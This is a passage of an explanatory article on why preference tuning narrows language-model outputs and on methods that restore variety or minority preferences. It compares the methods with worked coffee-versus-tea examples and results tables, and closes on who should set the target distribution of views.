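The easiest remedies, such as raising the sampling temperature, leave the model unchanged. If 80% of annotators prefer coffee to tea and β is 0.1, the optimal tuned model favours coffee by 4^10 to 1, and a temperature of 10 would bring the odds back to 4 to 1. This works if the answer is a single token, but in a long response the temperature applies to every token, and most alternatives to a given token are wrong. If the chance of a nonsensical token rises to 1% per step, 95% of 300-token responses will contain at least one.

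In practice, text breaks down at temperatures far below 10. Slocum and colleagues sampled two-sentence stories from a DPO-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and at a temperature of 1.4, one of their two published examples ends in fragments of code. They also gave a DPO-tuned model 128 attempts at each problem in a set of hard school maths problems. At a temperature of 1, it solved 49% of the problems at least once, compared with 54% at 1.1 and only 22% at 1.2.

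Min-p sampling delays the breakdown by discarding any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Slocum and colleagues set the fraction at a tenth, which let them raise the temperature as high as 4. But the rule can also discard a minority's answer. At a temperature of 4, the odds in the coffee example are still 32 to 1, so min-p would remove tea.

A prompt can also ask for several answers at once. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues have the model write, for example, five jokes with a probability for each, and a program can then draw one. They reason that a tuned model gives the most typical reply to any request, so a request for one joke produces a familiar joke, while a request for a distribution produces something closer to the variety in the pretraining text. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting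 did.

The probabilities a model states are less reliable than the variety of its answers. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could repeat a distribution given in the prompt, but its estimates of real survey results were far off. A developer who draws answers from such estimates will get a mixture of views, but not necessarily in the proportions found in any population. The method also uses more computation per answer, and it helps only if the user or developer thinks to ask for it.

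Some prompts add randomness without adding much variety. String Seed of Thought has the model generate a random string and use it to pick an answer. When *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested this on Qwen3 8B, 100 requests for a shade of blue produced 16 different shades, compared with 18 without the random string. The model's quality score on NoveltyBench, a set of requests with many good answers, fell from 4.90 to 0.46.

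### Separating entropy from the reference model

The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a reward for text that the reference model finds likely, and a single β controls both. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each part its own weight. Training maximises

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy with the reference model

The cross-entropy is the average surprise of the tuned model's responses under the reference model. With two answers, the optimum is

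tuned odds = (reference odds)^(β/α) × (annotators' odds)^(1/α)

If α equals β, this is the ordinary result for RLHF and DPO. A larger α makes the output less concentrated and weakens the reference model's influence. The table shows the 80/20 example with an even reference model and β = 0.1.

| α/β | Odds for the majority's answer | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 1,050,000 to 1 | 0.0001% |
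| 1.2 | 104,000 to 1 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 4 to 1 | 20% |

The method also reduces the effect of an unbalanced reference model. Suppose the reference model answers coffee 99% of the time, but only 40% of annotators prefer coffee to tea. With an ordinary KL penalty at β = 1, the tuned model still answers coffee 98.5% of the time. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, it answers coffee 51% of the time, much closer to the annotators' 40%.

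A developer can train on comparisons directly, as in DPO. If A is the preferred response and B the rejected one, the loss is

−ln σ(α ln [π(A)/π(B)] − β ln [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). At the optimum, the ratio α/β acts like a temperature on whole responses. It flattens the distribution but leaves the responses in the same order of probability, so a fluent response that was more likely than a garbled one remains more likely. Ordinary temperature works token by token and doesn't guarantee this.

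In chat tests, Slocum and colleagues compared the methods on three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs of measures. On six of the nine, it also beat the other sampling methods they tried, including min-p. They then had the models respond 32 times to each of 60 political statements. With Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 2, the stances varied about as much as with DPO at a temperature of 1.4, and the text was more coherent.

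The mathematics results show the cost. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems (school maths) that each model solved at least once.

| Method | Hard, 1 attempt | Hard, 128 attempts | Easy, 1 attempt | Easy, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.4 | 48.8 | 34.2 | 98.8 |
| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 1.2 | 54.1 | 26.4 | 98.5 |
| Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 | 1.2 | 58.3 | 24.3 | 98.4 |
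| Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.2 | 0.9 | 43.1 | 21.9 | 98.2 |

Extra variety helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts and the answers could be checked. It made results worse for users who wanted one answer to an easy problem. Performance was also sensitive near the best setting, where raising α/β from 1.1 to 1.2 turned a gain over DPO into a loss. When both methods used min-p sampling, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems, and Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard problems in MATH, a more difficult dataset.

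At α/β = 1.1, the setting that helped on the hard GSM8K problems, the answer preferred by a 20% minority of annotators would appear only about once in 300,000 responses. Slocum and colleagues also trained chat models at ratios up to 11, where the theory predicts shares close to the annotators' own. Those models' responses never became mostly nonsensical, but their quality fell. So proportional answers are possible in theory, but at a setting the researchers don't recommend. Their tests also measured the spread of stances, not whether the shares matched any group of people.

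### Matching the reward model's preferences

Xiao and colleagues start from the requirement that a tuned model should reproduce the preferences in the reward model exactly. They derive a differential equation that any suitable penalty must satisfy, and its solution is an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 and no reference model. Other terms can appear, but they don't change the optimum, which is

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

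An 80/20 split has a reward gap of ln 4, so the tuned model answers 80/20.

Removing the reference model creates a new problem, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense. Suppose there is one good answer and a million nonsensical ones, each with a reward 10 units lower. Each nonsensical answer is about 22,000 times less likely than the good one, but together they are about 45 times as likely. When Xiao and colleagues tried this objective on OPT-1.3B, the perplexity of its text, a standard measure of unpredictability, rose from about 7 to more than 2,300. Lower perplexity usually means that text reads more naturally.

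Their practical version applies the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference model is high enough, and uses the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. The table compares it with standard RLHF on Llama 2 7B at β = 1. The mismatch is the average KL divergence between the tuned model's relative probabilities for two sampled responses and the reward model's preference probabilities for the same pair.

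| Measure | Standard RLHF | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the reward model | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Average length | 108 | 254 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |

The mismatch fell by about 30%. With rewards scaled up tenfold, the improvement was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33 at best.

It is odd that a method with an entropy bonus lowered the measured entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their cut-off concentrates the model on responses that were already likely. Response length may also explain the result. An entropy of about 1 is far too low for whole responses of 100 tokens or more, so the figures are probably averages per token. Multiplying them by response length gives a total entropy of about 113 for standard RLHF and 201 for preference matching. The objective rewards the entropy of the whole response, which a model can increase by writing more.

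Preference matching also reproduces whatever is in the reward model, including errors. Xiao and colleagues require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer, so a developer needs a way to identify those prompts.

### Making good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the rewards instead. Their method is called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer, and the algorithm takes the good answer z that the reference model finds most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

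r(z) + β × (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

while answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. The less likely a good answer was before tuning, the larger its bonus. In the formula for the optimal model, the bonus cancels the reference probability exactly, so all the good answers become equally likely.

Suppose the reference model answers coffee 99% of the time and tea 1%, both answers have a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. Tea's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 99, or 1.46, and the optimal model gives each answer half the time. An ordinary KL penalty would keep the 99/1 split at any β. The change takes only a few lines of code. GX-Chen and colleagues report that it increased diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

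MARA suits tasks where an answer is either good or not, such as a maths problem with several valid methods. It doesn't reproduce a split in opinion. If annotators split 80/20 in favour of coffee over tea and both drinks pass the threshold, MARA's target is 50/50. If only coffee passes, tea gets no bonus and almost disappears from the outputs.

### Rewarding answers for being different

Another group of methods compares a model's responses to the same prompt and favours those that differ from the others. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) does this when choosing training pairs. The developer samples several responses, scores their quality, and labels the rarest good response as preferred and a common, poor response as rejected. DPO then trains on the pair as usual.

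*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, a method that rewards responses both for quality and for differing from one another. DARLING uses a classifier to decide which responses to a prompt are essentially the same, then multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it. If two of four jokes rely on the same pun, each of those two differs from two of the other three, so its score is multiplied by 2/3. The remaining two jokes keep their full scores.

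The researchers trained finished Llama assistants on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The table shows results for the eight-billion-parameter model. The win rate is adjusted for length and comes from a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges responses.

| Training | Different answers per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality reward only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
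| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the variety in the model's answers, while DARLING, which also rewards difference, kept all of it and produced better answers. Li and colleagues think rewarding difference makes the model explore more during training and so find better responses. DARLING also improved results on competition mathematics, both on single attempts and over many attempts.

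The diversity scores warrant some caution because the classifier that supplied the reward learned from the same human labels as the benchmark's classifier. One of the paper's examples also shows a side effect. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says that no explanation is necessary. The original 70-billion-parameter assistant answers "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it names three different shops in four attempts, but each answer includes a long justification.

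Multiplying quality by difference doesn't recover the annotators' split either. Suppose a model recommends coffee with probability q. A coffee answer differs from a share 1 − q of the other answers, and a tea answer differs from a share q. If we ignore the KL penalty, the model settles where

r_coffee × (1 − q) = r_tea × q

With an 80/20 split, the rewards could be 1.39 and 0, and the model would then always answer coffee. Adding ten to both rewards changes none of the preferences they predict, but the model would now answer coffee 53% of the time, because the balance depends on the reward scale's arbitrary zero point.

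Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward novelty as the language model writes each response. A small network predicts how the next token will change the model's internal state, and its prediction error is used as a bonus. The bonus is zero if the token was the model's top choice, and it shrinks as a pattern becomes familiar.

For summaries of Reddit posts by Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the share of distinct n-grams was 0.40 after SFT, 0.21 after ordinary RLHF and 0.28 with the novelty bonus. The bonus thus recovered about 37% of the variety in wording that RLHF had removed. By embedding similarity, it recovered only about 18%, so it seems to restore variety in phrasing more than in ideas. With the seven-billion-parameter version, it recovered about 8% of the variety in wording. Reward scores were at least as high as with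 ordinary RLHF.

### Variety only when the user wants it

DivPO, DARLING and the novelty bonus change the model's behaviour on every request, including those that have one correct answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* presents MoDA, a method that avoids this. During training, the system prompt is "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on up to six, with no description of the roles. Each role's response earns a diversity reward for its distance from the nearest response by another role. After training, a developer can get varied answers by running the same request under several roles. Without a role number, the model answers in its standard way.

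A response earns the diversity reward only if it passes a quality threshold, which the method sets by scoring five responses from the original model. When the researchers rewarded diversity alone, without this threshold, the outputs were the most varied of all, but accuracy collapsed when the model answered in its roles. Measured by embedding distance, the trained model was 77% more diverse than the original model given the same role numbers in its prompts.

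The table shows results on NoveltyBench for Qwen3 8B, including the paper's own retraining of DivPO and DARLING.

| Model | Embedding distance | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original, answering directly | 0.22 | 4.58 |
| DARLING (its original prompt source) | 0.34 | 4.00 |
| DivPO | 0.38 | 4.87 |
| MoDA | 0.47 | 5.47 |
| Original, reasoning first | 0.26 | 4.90 |
| MoDA, reasoning first | 0.80 | 3.39 |

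MoDA improved both variety and quality when the model answered directly, but when the model reasoned first, variety tripled and quality fell by almost a third. MoDA hardly increased variety on a task that asked for ideas for future scientific papers. DARLING looks much weaker here than in the tests by Li and colleagues. The two papers used different models and training set-ups, so neither ranks the methods conclusively.

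In one published example, the request was for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times, while MoDA's six roles named six different books, which is an improvement. But four of the five new titles contain the word "night", and some of the books, such as the crime novel *The Night Fire*, are less obvious fits for the request. The roles seem to have diverged partly by varying a title.

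All of these methods use a reward model to measure quality. That is reasonable for riddles and shades of blue. On a contested question, however, the reward model may score an unpopular view below the quality threshold, so the view gets no credit for being different. The language model can then end up producing many versions of the majority's position.

### Keeping disagreement in the reward model

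A reward model that gives each response a single score can't distinguish between annotators disagreeing about two responses and annotators considering them about equal. *Diverging Preferences* addresses this by training reward models to predict a mean and a variance for each response. When two responses have similar means, annotators probably consider them about equal if the variances are small and probably disagree if the variances are large. The best of these models improved AUROC for detecting diverging preferences by 0.16 over single-score models. Since the single-score models were close to 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, detection is now better than chance but still far from perfect.

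Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar approach, distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible values for each response. They tested it on the jailbreak prompts where a reward model trained on mixed instructions often preferred the harmful answer.

| How the reward scores a response | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
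| Ordinary single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average of the estimated range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Low end of the estimated range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating the range didn't help by itself, since using its average did worse than an ordinary reward. The improvement came from a cautious rule that judges each response by how badly it might be received. That rule makes sense for dangerous requests, but in politics or fiction it would favour whatever offends nobody, which could narrow the model's outputs further. A developer who can detect disagreement still has to decide whether the model should avoid the topic, ask a question, present several views or choose one.

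With MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues make that decision in favour of the worst-off group. The method alternates between sorting annotators into groups with similar preferences and fitting a reward for each group. It then trains the language model to increase the average reward of whichever group's average is currently lowest. They report that this improved the minority's win rate by more than 33% compared with ordinary RLHF, without harming the majority, and that the average across groups rose by more than 16%.

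Those experiments used simulated groups with clear-cut preferences. With real annotators, the developer has to decide how many groups to look for, and needs enough verdicts from each person to assign them to a group. The rule also gives a group of five people as much weight as a group of five thousand, so a small group with unusual demands could have a large effect on everyone's answers.

### Spread and protection are different goals

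An entropy bonus can restore variety without serving a minority's preferences, and a reward that protects those preferences can still leave the model with very few answers. Suppose a model can recommend espresso, latte, cappuccino, mocha or tea. Four people in five like the coffee drinks equally and prefer any of them to tea. The fifth prefers tea and has no preference among the coffees.

Each of the four coffee drinks beats tea 80/20 and ties with the other coffees, so the Bradley–Terry model fits these verdicts exactly, with a reward of ln 4 for each coffee drink and zero for tea. Under the entropy bonus that Xiao and colleagues derive, these rewards give each coffee drink a weight of 4 and tea a weight of 1. Tea therefore gets 1/17 of the answers, or about 6%, although 20% of people want it.

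MaxMin-RLHF trains a model to maximize the lowest group reward. If each group gives a reward of 1 to any drink it likes and 0 to the rest, and we ignore the KL penalty, the model does this by recommending tea half the time and coffee half the time. Every coffee gets the same reward, so the model may always choose espresso.

| | All coffee drinks | Tea | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's first choices | 80% | 20% | 2.3 bits |
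| Entropy bonus | 94% | 6% | 2.2 bits |
| MaxMin, with espresso as the only coffee | 50% | 50% | 1 bit |

The model with the entropy bonus has almost the same entropy as the population, but the tea drinkers' share has fallen by more than two thirds. This happens because there are four ways to recommend coffee and only one way to recommend tea. The same could happen with opinions if one side of an argument has more common phrasings than the other.

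MaxMin more than restores the tea drinkers' share using only two different answers, and adding a third option could reduce these to one. If the model could also suggest a pot of each, and both groups gave that answer a reward of 0.9, the best policy under MaxMin would be to suggest it every time. That policy would serve both groups well, even though its entropy would be zero.

### Choosing a target

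Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which a developer specifies how often the model should take each stance on a question and trains the model towards that distribution. Skobelev and colleagues' fine-tuning on survey answers has a similar aim, but its target comes from the people who answered the survey.

A target that sets the share of answers for each stance avoids the problem of the four coffee drinks, since all four would count as one stance. It also avoids the exponential amplification of a reward. If the target is 60/40, the best possible model splits its answers 60/40, and no penalty strength turns that into 98/2.

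Defining the target is difficult because the developer needs a list of stances for each question and a reliable way to label those stances in long answers. A model that matches a target on multiple-choice questions may not match it in conversation.

None of these algorithms determines what the target should be. For a question such as how to reduce income inequality, the target could be the shares in a national survey, equal shares for each serious position, or shares that reflect the evidence. A researcher who uses a model to simulate a survey needs the survey's shares. One response that sets out the main positions is usually more useful to someone asking for advice, and the target then applies to the content of each response rather than the frequency of different responses.

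The developer has to choose how often each view should appear or give that choice to someone else. Annotators can't make it by comparing pairs of responses, because nobody asks them about frequency. Keeping the existing training recipe doesn't avoid the choice, because the selection of annotators, the merging of their labels and the value of β already imply a target that nobody has examined.

The developer can reasonably set the target alone on matters of taste, or let users adjust a setting. On contested public questions, the people whose views are at stake have a better claim to set it than a company or its contractors. For example, a representative panel could set the target for a given country, with separate rules for questions of fact. Whoever decides, the developer should publish the target so that outsiders can check samples of the model's output against it.
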